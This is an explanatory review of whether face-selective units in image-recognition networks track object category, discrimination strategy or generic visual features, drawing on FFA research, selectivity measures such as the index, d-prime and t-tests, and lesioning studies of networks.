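# Do category-selective units in image networks track object category or discrimination strategy?

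## What category selectivity and discrimination strategy mean

Category selectivity is a stronger response to images of one category, such as faces, than to images of other categories. Researchers found it in neurons and brain regions, and later in artificial neural networks that recognise images. A discrimination strategy is the kind of information that a person or network uses to tell similar items apart, such as the shape of one part or the distance between two parts. Category and strategy are linked for faces, because people see many faces and usually need to identify each one. A neuron, brain region or network unit that responds to faces could therefore be detecting the category or supporting the strategy used to tell faces apart. It could also be responding to a shape or texture that faces happen to contain.

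### Units and layers

An image-recognition network takes the pixel values of an image and calculates a score for each label it has learned. The calculation runs through layers, each made up of many units. A unit computes one number for each image, using the numbers from earlier layers. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole image. A kernel is one such filter taken over all positions, and a unit is that filter at one position. Weights set how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right labels, and they normally stay fixed afterward. In a feedforward network, numbers pass only from earlier layers to later ones.

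Image networks develop category-selective units without anyone building them in by hand. Researchers find these units by running a localizer, a fixed set of images from several categories, through the network. A unit is category-selective if its average response to one category exceeds its response to the comparison categories by a set criterion. A unit that averages 8 for faces and 3 for everything else would meet most criteria, but this doesn't explain why it responds more to faces.

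### The fusiform face area

Neuroscientists first faced this problem with the fusiform face area (FFA), a patch of the human brain on the underside of the temporal lobe. Researchers find it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. They show a volunteer faces and other objects and look for places that respond more strongly to faces. McKone, Kanwisher and Duchaine (2007), in *Can generic expertise explain special processing for faces?*, report that the FFA responds at least twice as strongly to faces as to other object classes. Damage in the area where the FFA lies tends to cause prosopagnosia, a severe deficit in recognising faces.

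The FFA also responds to things other than faces. In *Complementary neural representations for faces and words*, Plaut and Behrmann list houses, cars and chess positions, and they argue that the region's specialisation is a matter of degree. Some of this response may reflect the coarseness of fMRI, because one voxel, the smallest volume it resolves, pools hundreds of thousands to millions of neurons. McKone and colleagues report that in single-neuron recordings from a face-selective patch of monkey cortex, 97% of the visually responsive cells were strongly face-selective. Researchers can avoid this measurement problem in a network because they can read every unit exactly, but the responses are still difficult to interpret.

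### What there is to see in a face

In a photograph of a woman called Anna, her narrow grey eyes and full lower lip are featural information, meaning the shape, colour or texture of single parts. Her eyes sit above her nose and her nose above her mouth. This basic layout, which all members of a category share, is the first-order arrangement. It is enough to identify the picture as a face, but not to tell whose face it is. Anna's eyes are also a few millimetres further apart than her sister's. Exact distances like this, which differ between members of a category, are second-order spacing. Configural information covers everything about how the parts are arranged, both first-order and second-order.

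*Why Faces Are and Are Not Special* (Diamond and Carey, 1986) introduced the idea of second-order spacing and a test for which categories have it. One can mark corresponding points on any two faces, such as the tip of the nose, the left pupil and the bottom of the chin, and average them, and the result is recognisably another face. Two arbitrary landscapes have no such corresponding points. They can still differ in the distance between a rock and a tree, but they share no common layout from which that distance could deviate.

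Holistic processing is perceiving an item as a whole, so that a change in one part alters how the others look. The standard demonstration is the composite effect, in which two identical top halves of a face look different when they are joined to the bottom halves of two other people's faces. Viewers become slower or less accurate at judging the top halves the same. The effect weakens when the bottom halves are shifted sideways, out of alignment with the top halves. A related finding, the part–whole effect, is that people recognise someone's nose better inside that person's face than on its own.

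The inversion effect is the loss of recognition accuracy when an item is upside down. Inverting a picture doesn't change its parts or the distances between them, so the loss must come from the viewer. The effect is unusually large for faces. Diamond and Carey cite experiments by Robert Yin in which inversion reduced accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for faces and by 2 to 10 points for houses, aeroplanes, bridges and other objects. Many psychologists explain this by saying that people process upright faces holistically but rely on individual parts when a face is upside down. The inversion effect does not show this directly, so they rely on the composite and part–whole effects for direct evidence.

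### Why a response to faces is ambiguous

Suppose a unit or a brain region responds strongly to a picture of Anna's face and weakly to a picture of a house. The two pictures differ in category, but faces are also a class whose members most people tell apart individually, many times a day, partly by the spacing of their features. Most adults know thousands of faces, while few people other than breeders could tell ten dogs of one breed apart. Tarr and Gauthier's (2000) central argument is that any comparison of faces with other objects mixes up category with how finely people classify the objects and how practised they are at doing so, unless the experimenter varies these separately.

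Selectivity for faces on a localizer is compatible with two different tasks, detecting a face and identifying one. Tsao and Livingstone (2008) point out in *Mechanisms of Face Perception* that detection requires the features all faces share, while identification requires the features that set one face apart, so a good detector should be bad at identification.

Three accounts of selective units follow from this. On the category account, the units respond to a particular category and are used to process it. On the strategy account, they support a discrimination strategy that could be used for any category but is used most for faces. On the feature-space account, they are tuned to general visual features that the preferred category happens to contain, such as rounded outlines or dark patches above a lighter one.

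### The expertise hypothesis and the reply to it

In research on humans, the closest idea to the strategy account is the expertise hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the special treatment of faces comes from general mechanisms that a person can use for any category whose members share a layout, after enough practice telling those members apart.

Diamond and Carey first tested 16 students on faces and landscapes, which both differ in the spatial arrangement of similar parts. The students recognised 90% of the faces and 88% of the landscapes when the pictures were upright, and 71% and 79% when they were upside down. Inversion therefore lowered recognition by 19 points for faces and 9 for landscapes, so distinctive spatial relations alone did not produce a face-sized effect. Diamond and Carey reasoned that landscapes lack the shared layout that faces have. Dogs also share a layout, but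 most people lack practice at telling individual dogs apart. So they showed dog-show judges and breeders photographs of pedigree dogs, pairing animals of the same breed with similar stances and coats. Inversion disrupted memory for dogs as much as memory for faces in experts who knew the breed well enough to tell its individual dogs apart.

Isabel Gauthier, Michael Tarr and their collaborators then tried to create expertise in the laboratory. They trained people on Greebles, invented animal-like objects that share a layout and differ in the shape of small protruding parts. Training took about seven hours over at least four days, according to Brown University. Afterwards, Greebles produced activity in the right middle fusiform gyrus similar to the activity during face recognition. Novices did not show this similarity. The measurement covers a small region of cortex in a handful of people,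 so it cannot show whether the same neurons handled both categories.

McKone and colleagues wrote the fullest reply in defense of the "domain-specific" view, which ties the machinery to one domain, faces. Their most damaging point is that nobody had published a replication of the original dog-expert study in twenty years, and when McKone's group repeated the procedure with dog experts of 20 years' experience, experts and novices showed the same inversion effect for dogs. They suspect that the original experts already knew some of the champion dogs in the photographs. They also found no composite effect for objects of expertise in any available study.

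Evidence from brain-damaged patients also counts against the expertise hypothesis. If one mechanism served both faces and objects of expertise, brain damage should impair both abilities or neither. After an aneurysm, a man known as RM recognised hardly any faces but could still name more makes, models and years of car than healthy controls. MX, a farmer, could recognise people's faces but could no longer recognise his cows.

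The imaging evidence was weaker for both views. McKone and colleagues counted eight fMRI studies that tested whether the FFA responds more strongly to objects of expertise. Three found small but significant increases, two found trends short of significance and three found no increase. McKone and colleagues attribute the increases to attention, since car enthusiasts pay more attention to cars, and all five studies that allowed a comparison found larger expertise effects outside the FFA than inside it. In *The fusiform face area subserves face perception, not generic within-category identification*, Grill-Spector and colleagues (2004) had earlier found that FFA activity tracked, trial by trial, whether people detected and identified faces, but did not track identification of most other objects, including cars seen by car experts.

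The dispute continued. In *Visual expertise with pictures of cars correlates with RT magnitude of the car inversion effect*, Rossion and Curran (2010) found that people who know more about cars show a larger inversion effect for cars, at least in response times. In *High-resolution imaging of expertise reveals reliable object selectivity in the fusiform face area*, McGugin, Gatenby and colleagues (2012) scanned at finer resolution and reported that FFA responses to objects correlated with perceptual skill. The behavioural and patient evidence still seems to favour the domain-specific side, but it is less clear whether practice with objects other than faces changes the FFA at all.

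### Crossing category with strategy

Most of these experiments vary practice, and the strategy has to be guessed. In *Face Perception* (*Neuron*, 2004), Yovel and Kanwisher varied strategy directly. Volunteers saw pairs of faces or pairs of houses and had to tell the two members apart. The members differed either in the shape of their parts or only in the distances between parts. Yovel and Kanwisher call the second version the "configuration" task; here it is called a spacing task. This two-by-two design crosses category with strategy. They measured the FFA's response with fMRI and tested how much worse volunteers performed when the pictures were upside down.

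The table shows what each account predicts for the average response of a selective unit or region. **All numbers are invented** to illustrate the pattern.

| Account | Faces, parts differ | Faces, spacing differs | Houses, parts differ | Houses, spacing differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Strategy (the strategy being spacing) | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Feature-space, ordinary houses | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
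| Feature-space, houses drawn with face-like features | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The FFA responded much more to faces than to houses, but it did not respond more during the spacing task than during the part task. In the behavioural results, inverting faces impaired performance as much when the parts differed as when the spacing differed, while inverting houses impaired it in neither task. Yovel and Kanwisher concluded that the mechanisms involved are specific to faces rather than to any one process.

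This is strong evidence against a general-purpose spacing mechanism in the FFA, but much weaker evidence against the other rivals. The rows for the category account and the feature-space account are identical for ordinary houses, so the design would need images that have face-like features but are not faces to separate the two. The result is also compatible with the expertise hypothesis, whose supporters would expect a low response to houses in both tasks because the volunteers had no special practice at telling houses apart.

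The columns have another problem. In *The Part Task of the Part-Spacing Paradigm Is Not a Pure Measurement*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2009) argued that swapping the eyes or mouth in an intact face does not isolate featural information, because the normal layout still triggers holistic processing and a mouth of a new shape also changes the distances around it. They asked 19 people to detect part changes in intact faces and in faces with the same parts rearranged into a non-face layout. Inversion reduced accuracy for the intact faces but made no significant difference for the scrambled ones. Six students with self-reported prosopagnosia did worse than controls on intact faces and equally well on scrambled ones, although a questionnaire and an interview are weak evidence for that diagnosis.

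If Zhu and colleagues are right, the equal inversion effects for parts and spacing may mean that both tasks engage one holistic process. Individual differences also suggest this. According to *What can individual differences reveal about face processing?*, people who are good at spotting part changes in upright faces are also good at spotting spacing changes, but the correlation is about zero for inverted faces and for houses. This pattern fits the category account and a strategy account equally well, if the strategy is holistic processing and people apply it to upright faces.

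Different changes in spacing also have different effects. *The sensitivity to replacement and displacement of the eyes region* describes work by Goffaux and Rossion in which moving the eyes up or down produced a large inversion effect, while moving them closer together or further apart produced a small one, about the size of the effect for replacing the eyes. Whether parts and spacing show similar inversion effects can therefore depend on which distances the experimenter changes.

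### Why the design does not carry over to a network

A person in a scanner can attend to a face's lips on one trial and to the gap between its eyes on the next, and the brain's response may change with the question being asked. A fixed feedforward network doesn't receive the question as an input, so the response of unit *i* to image *x*, written a<sub>i</sub>(x), depends only on the image and the weights.

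Directly copying Yovel and Kanwisher's experiment in a network would therefore be misleading. The part set and the spacing set contain small variations on the same few faces, so a face-selective unit will have nearly the same average response to both. The researcher would then report "no preference for spacing" for almost any such unit, whatever its role. This null result is close to guaranteed in a network, whereas it was informative in the FFA because the experiment could have found a preference.

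Strategy therefore has to vary in some other way, for example through training. A researcher can train one network to tell items apart by their parts and another to tell them apart by the spacing of those parts, then compare the selective units that develop. Because the two networks have different weights, their units don't correspond one to one, so the researcher has to compare populations of units.

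A researcher can instead manipulate the images, provided that they measure how much a unit's response changes within a pair of images rather than its average response. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a unit's response is 9.0 to a picture of Anna, 8.9 to Anna with someone else's eyes and 6.0 to Anna with her own eyes moved apart. The unit responds strongly to all three pictures but is sensitive to spacing, which the average would hide. The two changes must alter the pixels by a similar amount, or the unit may simply be responding to the larger change.

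The strategy can also vary in the readout, a simple classifier trained to answer one question from the units' outputs. The same units can feed one readout for part differences and another for spacing differences. Lesioning the selective units, which means setting them to zero and measuring which abilities are lost, then shows which readout depends on them. But a readout may use information that the network never uses to produce its own answers, so a lesion that harms the readout need not harm the network's own recognition of faces.

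## How units are identified as face-selective

Researchers must identify face-selective units before they can lesion them or study their responses. A common localizer for both brains and networks is fLoc, a set of photographs from a vision laboratory at Stanford University. *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* (2025) used fLoc with three volunteers, who lay in a scanner and saw blocks of 12 pictures from one category, with each picture shown for 0.4 seconds. The research team estimated how strongly each voxel responded to each category and compared the estimates with a statistical test. They defined regions such as the FFA as the voxels that passed the test and fell within the region's usual location in other people.

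The researcher's choices at each step of the procedure affect which units in a network count as face-selective.

### From images to a list of units

The researcher begins by choosing images. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, used the fLoc images, which include 288 each of faces, scenes, bodies, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled pictures. All are greyscale, and their low-level properties are matched across categories. Otherwise, a unit that responds to bright images would look face-selective if the faces were brighter.

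The researcher then runs every image through the network once and records the output of every unit. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, has 256 kernels at 13 × 13 positions, or 43,264 units. Each unit's outputs form a row of 1,584 numbers, one for each image. All the variation within a row comes from differences between images.

Some researchers score kernels instead of units. They combine a kernel's outputs over all positions by taking the mean, maximum or L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). A kernel can then count as selective even if it responds at a different position for each face.

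Next, the researcher compares the unit's responses across categories. Pooling all the non-face images into a single average can hide a strong response to one category. Suppose a unit's average response is 8 to faces, 7 to bodies, and 1 each to scenes and objects. The pooled non-face average is only 3, so the unit looks strongly face-selective even though it barely distinguishes faces from bodies. Dipani and Ratan Murty avoid this problem by comparing faces with each category separately and keeping only the units that pass every comparison.

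Researchers label a unit face-selective if its score passes a threshold. Among tens of thousands of units, some will pass only because of the particular photographs in the localizer, so the last step is to repeat the measurement on new images. Reusing the images that selected the units, a mistake neuroscientists call double dipping, would almost guarantee a good result. Dipani and Ratan Murty used a separate set of 80 images each of faces, scenes, bodies and objects.

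### The formulas

The face selectivity index (FSI) compares the average response to faces, F, with the average response to everything else, N:

FSI = (F − N) / (F + N)

An index of 0 means equal responses, and an index of 1/3 means the response to faces is twice as strong as the response to other objects. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* (Raman and Hosoya, 2020) used 1/3 as the cut-off for network units, with 50 faces, 50 objects and a blank image as the baseline. The index stops making sense if either average falls below the baseline, because F + N can then be close to zero. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* therefore sets the index to 1 when faces raise a neuron's response above baseline and other objects lower it, and to −1 in the opposite case.

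The index ignores how much a unit's response varies from image to image. The second measure, d-prime or d′, takes this into account by dividing the difference by the spread:

d′ = (F − N) / √((s<sub>F</sub>² + s<sub>N</sub>²) / 2)

Here s<sub>F</sub> and s<sub>N</sub> are the standard deviations of the responses to faces and non-faces. A d′ of 1 means that the two average responses are one standard deviation apart. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* uses this formula for neurons. In *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses*, electrodes in the face patches of four monkeys had average d′ values from 1.46 to 3.71, while electrodes in the primary visual cortex of a fifth monkey, where face selectivity is not expected, had an average of 0.15. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* sets a cut-off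 much lower than the face-patch averages, counting a neuron as face-selective if its peak d′ is at least 0.2.

The third measure is the t-test, which also takes into account the number of images. If C is the average response to one comparison category and n is the number of images in each category, then

t = (F − C) / √(s<sub>F</sub>²/n<sub>F</sub> + s<sub>C</sub>²/n<sub>C</sub>)

When both categories have n images, t equals d′ × √(n/2), so the same unit gets a higher t-value from a larger localizer. Dipani and Ratan Murty required t to exceed 7 in every comparison. With 288 images per category, √(288/2) is 12, so a unit needs a d′ of about 0.58 to reach that threshold. With 20 images per category, the same d′ would give a t-value below 2.

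A unit with a t-value of 7, which corresponds to a p-value of about 7 in a trillion, can still have heavily overlapping responses to the two categories. If its d′ is 0.58 and its responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen face will produce a stronger response than a randomly chosen object only about 66% of the time.

Significance and strength can differ even more when researchers test a whole group of units. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports 339 face-selective units whose preference for faces over all other categories has a t-value of 27.4 but a d′ of only 0.36. The t-test compares responses across the units, so a high value means that they consistently respond more to faces, even if the difference is small.

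### Two units with the same index

Imagine a localizer with 100 faces and 100 other images. One unit responds to every face, with an average of 6, and gives an average of 2 for everything else. Another unit responds to any pair of dark spots side by side. It gives 8 when an image contains such a pair and 0 when it doesn't. Seventy-five of the faces show two dark eyes, while the others are in profile or have their eyes closed. Twenty-five of the other images also contain a pair of dark spots, such as the holes in a power socket or two buttons on a coat. **All numbers are invented.**

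| | Unit that responds to every face | Unit that responds to two dark spots |
|---|---|---|
| Average for faces | 6 | 6 |
| Average for other images | 2 | 2 |
| Face selectivity index | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 1 | about 3.5 |
| d′ | 4 | about 1.2 |
| t | about 28 | about 8 |
| Response to a new picture of a power socket | about 2 | 8 |
| Response to a new face with closed eyes | about 6 | 0 |

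The index doesn't distinguish the two units. Their d′ and t-values differ, but both units would pass every cut-off mentioned so far. Comparing faces with each category separately would exclude the dark-spot unit only if the spots were concentrated in one category rather than scattered across sockets, buttons and windows. If a quarter of the images were cars and every car had two dark headlights, for instance, the unit would respond more to cars than to faces.

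New images may not help either, because another set of ordinary faces and objects will contain dark spots in roughly the same proportions, and the dark-spot unit will pass again. Telling the units apart requires images that break the usual link between faces and dark spots, as in the last two rows of the table.

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with real neurons. Ponce, Livingstone, Kreiman and colleagues (2022) point out that "face neurons" in monkeys also respond somewhat to clocks, fruits and single eyes, and ask whether these neurons are selective for faces as a category or for visual features related to faces.

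### Four measures on one network

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, tested how much the choice of measure matters. They ran the fLoc images through a network trained to recognise both faces and objects, and scored the units in five of its convolutional layers with four measures: the index, d′, t-tests and the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. The last of these ranks all the responses and tests whether those to faces tend to rank higher.

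| Measure | Rule for a face-selective unit | Largest share of units in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Face selectivity index | above 0.3 | 20% |
| d′ | above 0.65 | at most 3% |
| Rank-sum test | p below 0.001 | at most 3% |
| Separate t-tests | p below 0.05 against every category, corrected for multiple tests | at most 3% |

The index probably selects so many more units because many units don't respond to most images. Suppose a unit's response is 10 for four of 288 faces and two of 288 non-face images, and 0 for the rest. Its average response is twice as high for faces, so its index is 1/3 and it passes. But its d′ is only about 0.07, because its response is 0 for nearly all of the faces.

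For whole kernels, by contrast, the d′ measure was the most lenient and selected up to 35% of kernels. This may be because a kernel's response, once combined across positions, depends less on where each part of the face falls and so varies less between faces. Combining positions by taking the mean selected fewer kernels than taking the maximum or the L2 norm. Only the index showed a clear increase in selectivity in deeper layers, so a claim that a network becomes more face-selective from layer to layer may depend on the measure.

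Lesioning provides a check that doesn't rely on a selectivity formula. The researcher removes each kernel in turn and ranks the kernels by how much face-recognition accuracy the network loses. To show that the loss is specific to faces, the researcher also has to measure the loss on another task, such as naming objects, and compare it with the effect of removing randomly chosen kernels. Lesioning can still miss a kernel's contribution if another kernel carries the same information, because removing either one may do no harm, even though removing both would.

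Lado and Dobs compared lesioning ranks with scores from four selectivity measures for the kernels in the last convolutional layer. The face selectivity index matched the lesioning ranks best, with a rank correlation of −0.29. The correlation is negative probably because the most important kernel has rank 1. Even this best measure accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the lesioning ranks. The other three measures ranked the kernels similarly to each other, but differently from both the lesioning ranks and the index.

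Lado and Dobs also compared the measures by training linear classifiers to identify 100 people, using ten photographs of each. Each classifier used 96 of the kernels selected by one of the four measures. Accuracy was very similar for all four, which they take to mean that the measures capture comparable information about identity. That may be right, but the four sets of kernels could overlap, and Lado and Dobs report no comparison with 96 random kernels. Without that comparison, the result doesn't show that face-selective kernels are any better at identifying people than the rest of the layer.

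### Untrained networks

The criterion also affects whether a network needs training to develop face-selective units. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and showed it 200 images each of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each other class (rank-sum test, p < 0.001, uncorrected for the number of units). Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units, about 0.6% of the fifth convolutional layer, met this criterion.

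Baek and colleagues then tested the selected units with four new sets of faces. As a group, the units responded more to the new faces than to non-face images, and more to intact faces than to scrambled ones. Other categories had selective units too. In one analysis, 772 units were selective for horns and 465 for faces, and other random networks had units selective for 39 of the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the researchers trained networks on ImageNet with faces added, the number of face-selective units fell, but the remaining ones became more selective.

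Dipani and Ratan Murty concluded instead that training is essential, after testing five random versions of each of four untrained network designs, including AlexNet. None of the 20 networks met their criterion for selectivity across faces, bodies and scenes at t > 7. They report in their methods section only that "several" of the networks had no selective units above this threshold, so the others may have had some. When they lowered the threshold to t > 3, they found selective units, but the selectivity didn't hold consistently on new images.

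The thresholds are easier to compare as d′ values. If responses roughly follow a bell curve, Baek and colleagues' criterion, with 200 images per class, corresponds to a d′ of about 0.33 against each class. Dipani and Ratan Murty's strict threshold, which is their main one, corresponds to 0.58, and their lenient one to 0.25. A unit with a d′ of 0.4 would therefore count as face-selective in the first study but not under the strict threshold of the second.

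With a low threshold, hundreds of units can also count as selective when their true bias is weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every unit in AlexNet's fifth layer has a true d′ of 0.1 between faces and one other class. With 200 images per class, the particular images used will typically shift the measured d′ by about 0.1 in either direction. About 1 unit in 90, or nearly 500 units, will then reach 0.33 by chance. The number would be lower if faces had to beat five classes at once. With the strict threshold and 288 images per category, practically no unit would pass.

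Validation on new images should expose these units that passed by chance, because their average d′ would fall back to 0.1. Baek and colleagues used new image sets that contained only faces, whereas Dipani and Ratan Murty replaced the images in every category. A unit can pass the localizer partly because it responds unusually weakly to the particular chairs and flowers in it, and replacing only the faces would leave that advantage in place.

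In another test, Baek and colleagues did use new images from every class. They trained a classifier to detect faces from the outputs of the 465 face-selective units, and it did about as well as one using all 43,264 units. But a classifier using units selective for other classes did comparably well, so this doesn't confirm that the face-selective units were special.

Differences in threshold and validation probably explain most of the disagreement, but the studies also compared faces with different categories and set the random weights differently. The results are compatible if random networks have weak biases towards faces and strong selectivity that carries over to new images requires training. An untrained network hasn't learned a task, so the weak biases can't have developed to serve face recognition or any discrimination strategy. They must come from how random filters respond to the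 visual features in the images.

### Comparison with the human brain

Dipani and Ratan Murty tested 35 trained networks that differed in design, training images and training objective. All of them had category-selective units, and the selectivity held on new images. The next question was whether their face-selective units resemble the FFA in more than their preference for faces.

For the human data, Dipani and Ratan Murty used the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people saw the same 515 photographs three times each in an fMRI scanner. They averaged the responses across each person's FFA, which gives one number for each photograph, and did the same across each network's face-selective units. They then correlated the two lists of 515 numbers. Because fMRI is noisy, they corrected each correlation for the reliability of the measurements:

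corrected r = r<sub>12</sub> / √(r<sub>11</sub> × r<sub>22</sub>)

Here r<sub>12</sub> is the correlation between the two lists, and r<sub>11</sub> and r<sub>22</sub> measure how consistently each brain or network responds to repeats of the same images. A network is perfectly consistent, so its value is 1.

Different people's FFA responses had a median corrected correlation of 0.98. The best network, a model trained on images and text, fell short of the human level by 0.32. The gap was 0.25 for body-selective units and 0.31 for scene-selective units. Dipani and Ratan Murty also gave each network an advantage by choosing the layer whose selective units best matched the brain on a separate set of 485 photographs.

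Averages can hide differences between individual units, so Dipani and Ratan Murty also compared patterns of responses. They calculated how much the pattern across face-selective units differed between every pair of photographs, did the same for the FFA's voxels, and correlated the two sets of differences. The best network's gap for faces rose to 0.43.

*Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026), a conference abstract, reports median correlations across nine brain regions of 0.71 between people and 0.56 between networks and people. The gap was larger for patterns, where the medians were 0.47 and 0.21. The abstract doesn't mention a noise correction, which may be why the human correlations are lower. No network reached the human level in either analysis.

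The 515 photographs show a wide variety of everyday scenes, and *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* notes that most of its 700 photographs from the same dataset did not prominently feature faces. The correlations therefore depend heavily on responses to things other than faces. This makes the test more demanding than a localizer, but a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a network and the FFA respond differently to different faces.

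A stricter threshold didn't eliminate the gap. Dipani and Ratan Murty varied it from t > 3 to t > 11 for both units and voxels, and the smallest median gap for face-selective patterns was 0.41. They also tried selecting units without the localizer, by picking the unit that best matched each voxel's responses on other photographs. The median gap for faces was then 0.22 for average responses and 0.50 for patterns.

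Dipani and Ratan Murty found that changing the localizer greatly changed which units it selected. The second localizer consisted of frames from colour videos of faces, bodies, scenes and objects. To measure the overlap, they divided the number of units that both localizers selected by the number that at least one selected. Two sets of 100 units that share 50 would have an overlap of 50/150, or one third. The overlap between localizers was significantly lower than the overlap between two halves of the same localizer, so some of the change came from the kind of images, not just from using a different sample.

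Finally, Dipani and Ratan Murty tested whether the selective units are important for predicting brain responses. They used regression to predict each voxel's response from a weighted combination of a layer's outputs, fitting the weights on 485 photographs and testing the predictions on the other 515. Removing the category-selective units had little effect, while using only those units made the predictions substantially worse, so the units were neither necessary nor sufficient. The information that predicts the FFA seems to be spread across the layer.

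This kind of lesion affects only the regression, so the result doesn't conflict with *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, in which Prince, Alvarez and Konkle found that lesioning selective units in their models caused selective recognition deficits.

### What the label establishes

If a unit's preference for faces holds on new images of every category, that preference is unlikely to result from quirks of the original photographs. The unit is then worth testing further, but calling it "face-selective" doesn't establish whether the network uses it to recognise faces.

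Labeling a unit face-selective also doesn't establish which of the category, strategy and feature-space accounts is correct. The label could apply to a unit that detects faces, one that responds to differences in feature spacing between upright faces, or one that responds to two dark spots.

Comparisons with animal faces suggest that the choice of faces in the localizer also matters. In one person and one network, Dipani and Ratan Murty noticed that face-selective units distinguished human from animal faces much more sharply than the FFA did. They confirmed the difference with new photographs, seven other people and ten networks. They suggest that the units may overemphasise visual cues related to human faces. On this evidence, "human-face-selective" would describe many of the units better, although even that name does not specify which cues they respond to.

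Other tests show a closer match to the brain. Janini (2025) collected images that test classic effects in the FFA and a scene-selective brain region, repeated the experiments with fMRI, and then tested a self-supervised network, trained without category labels. The network's face- and scene-selective features showed many of the same effects but also had some specific shortcomings. Selective units can therefore reproduce well-known findings about the FFA and still differ from it on a broad range of photographs. Dipani and Ratan Murty recommend using localizers that mirror those in human neuroscience and checking that conclusions hold with more than one localizer.

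## The view that selective units track the category

In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun described the FFA as a module specialised for face perception. Kanwisher has continued to argue for specialised face machinery, with colleagues including Galit Yovel and Katharina Dobs. On this view, the machinery is engaged by a face in the image, regardless of the kind of comparison the viewer has to make. Typical evidence for this view is Yovel and Kanwisher's finding that the FFA responds more strongly to faces than to houses, but no more strongly during spacing tasks than during part tasks.

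The category account of network units can mean two things. The semantic claim is that a unit responds to the category however an artist or photographer depicts it. The functional claim is that the network uses the unit for that category and little else.

A unit could satisfy the semantic claim without the functional claim, or the reverse. If a unit responds to photographs of faces, cartoon faces and the printed word "face", but the network also relies on it to recognise hats, only the semantic claim is true of it. Only the functional claim is true of a unit that responds just to photographs of upright faces and that the network needs for nothing except recognising people. The domain-specific view of the FFA is mainly a functional claim, so it doesn't require the region to respond to the word "face". Researchers can test the semantic claim by varying how the category is depicted, but testing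 the functional claim requires an intervention such as lesioning.

### Networks trained on faces, on objects and on both

The main evidence for the functional claim in networks comes from Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*. They asked why a brain would process faces and objects separately. The separation could be an accident of evolution, or it could have a computational reason, if the features best for recognising faces are poor for recognising objects.

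To test the computational explanation, they trained two convolutional networks with the same design, VGG16, one to identify people from their faces and the other to sort objects into categories. They then tested how well each network's features transferred to the other task, and found that features that were good for one task were not necessarily good for the other. *A tale of two lexica*, a later study of word recognition, summarises the result: each network did worse than the other on the task it had not been trained for.

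A single network trained on both tasks might still learn features that suit both instead of keeping the tasks apart, so Dobs and colleagues trained a third network on the two tasks together. The tasks shared every layer up to the final scores, and the design reserved no kernels for faces. This network performed about as well as the two single-task networks.

They then lesioned this network one kernel at a time to see how it had solved the problem, and ranked the kernels by importance for faces and, separately, for objects. Next, they removed the highest-ranked kernels for one task as a group and tested the network on both tasks.

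Removing the top face kernels impaired face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing the top object kernels did the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is stronger evidence than a single dissociation, which could arise simply because face recognition is the more fragile task. If that were the explanation here, removing the object kernels would also have impaired face recognition more.

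Dobs and colleagues removed the kernels that ranked highest for faces, so a loss on faces was almost certain. The much smaller loss on objects is the informative result, because the same kernels could have been important for both tasks.

The two tasks shared the early layers and began to separate in the middle layers. This is plausible, because early layers detect edges and colours, which help with any image, while later layers combine them into more specific patterns. The functional claim therefore applies, at most, to the middle and late layers.

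Dobs and colleagues selected kernels by their importance for a task, not by their response to a localizer, and Lado and Dobs later found only a weak relationship between the two. The 2022 double dissociation is therefore evidence about the kernels needed for face recognition, many of which may not be the most face-selective. Prince and colleagues provide more direct evidence about selective units, because they removed localizer-defined units and found selective recognition deficits.

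Evidence from the brain also suggests that the FFA's features are well suited to identifying people. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* fitted networks to the responses of individual brain regions and tested whether the networks' features could support particular tasks. Features from the FFA network were better for identifying faces than features from the other regions' networks or from a network trained on a task. This result is about whole networks, and it does not show that the FFA network's features would be useless for telling apart members of another category.

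Some later work that builds on the 2022 result complicates the category account. *A tale of two lexica* reports that its results agree with those of Dobs and colleagues, but the division it describes is between different things that a listener or speaker does with words. If networks develop separate features whenever two tasks make different demands, a division between faces and objects could reflect the tasks rather than the categories.

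Networks don't always divide in this way, either. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, studied small artificial networks whose structure they could control precisely. Building a network out of separate modules did not generally make the modules specialise. They specialised only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and did so more readily when the network had few resources. The conditions may differ in a large image network, but these results suggest that the division between faces and objects depends on how the training material is organised.

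### Category and level of discrimination

The 2022 two-task network always had to tell faces apart as individuals, but it only had to sort objects into kinds, such as chairs and lamps. Category and level of discrimination therefore varied together.

| | Sort into kinds | Tell individuals apart |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Not trained | Trained |
| Other objects | Trained | Not trained |

A supporter of the strategy account can describe the "face kernels" as kernels for fine discrimination among items that share a layout. Removing them would impair face recognition because only faces required this kind of discrimination. Object recognition would survive because chairs and lamps differ in basic shape. Both accounts therefore predict the double dissociation.

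The face and object photographs also came from separate collections, and faces resemble one another far more than assorted objects do. On the feature-space account, the network could have divided its kernels by the visual features in each collection.

Dobs and colleagues partly addressed these problems by training networks on objects together with other categories, including food and cars. These networks also separated the tasks, to varying degrees, so separation is not unique to faces and does not require a built-in preference for them.

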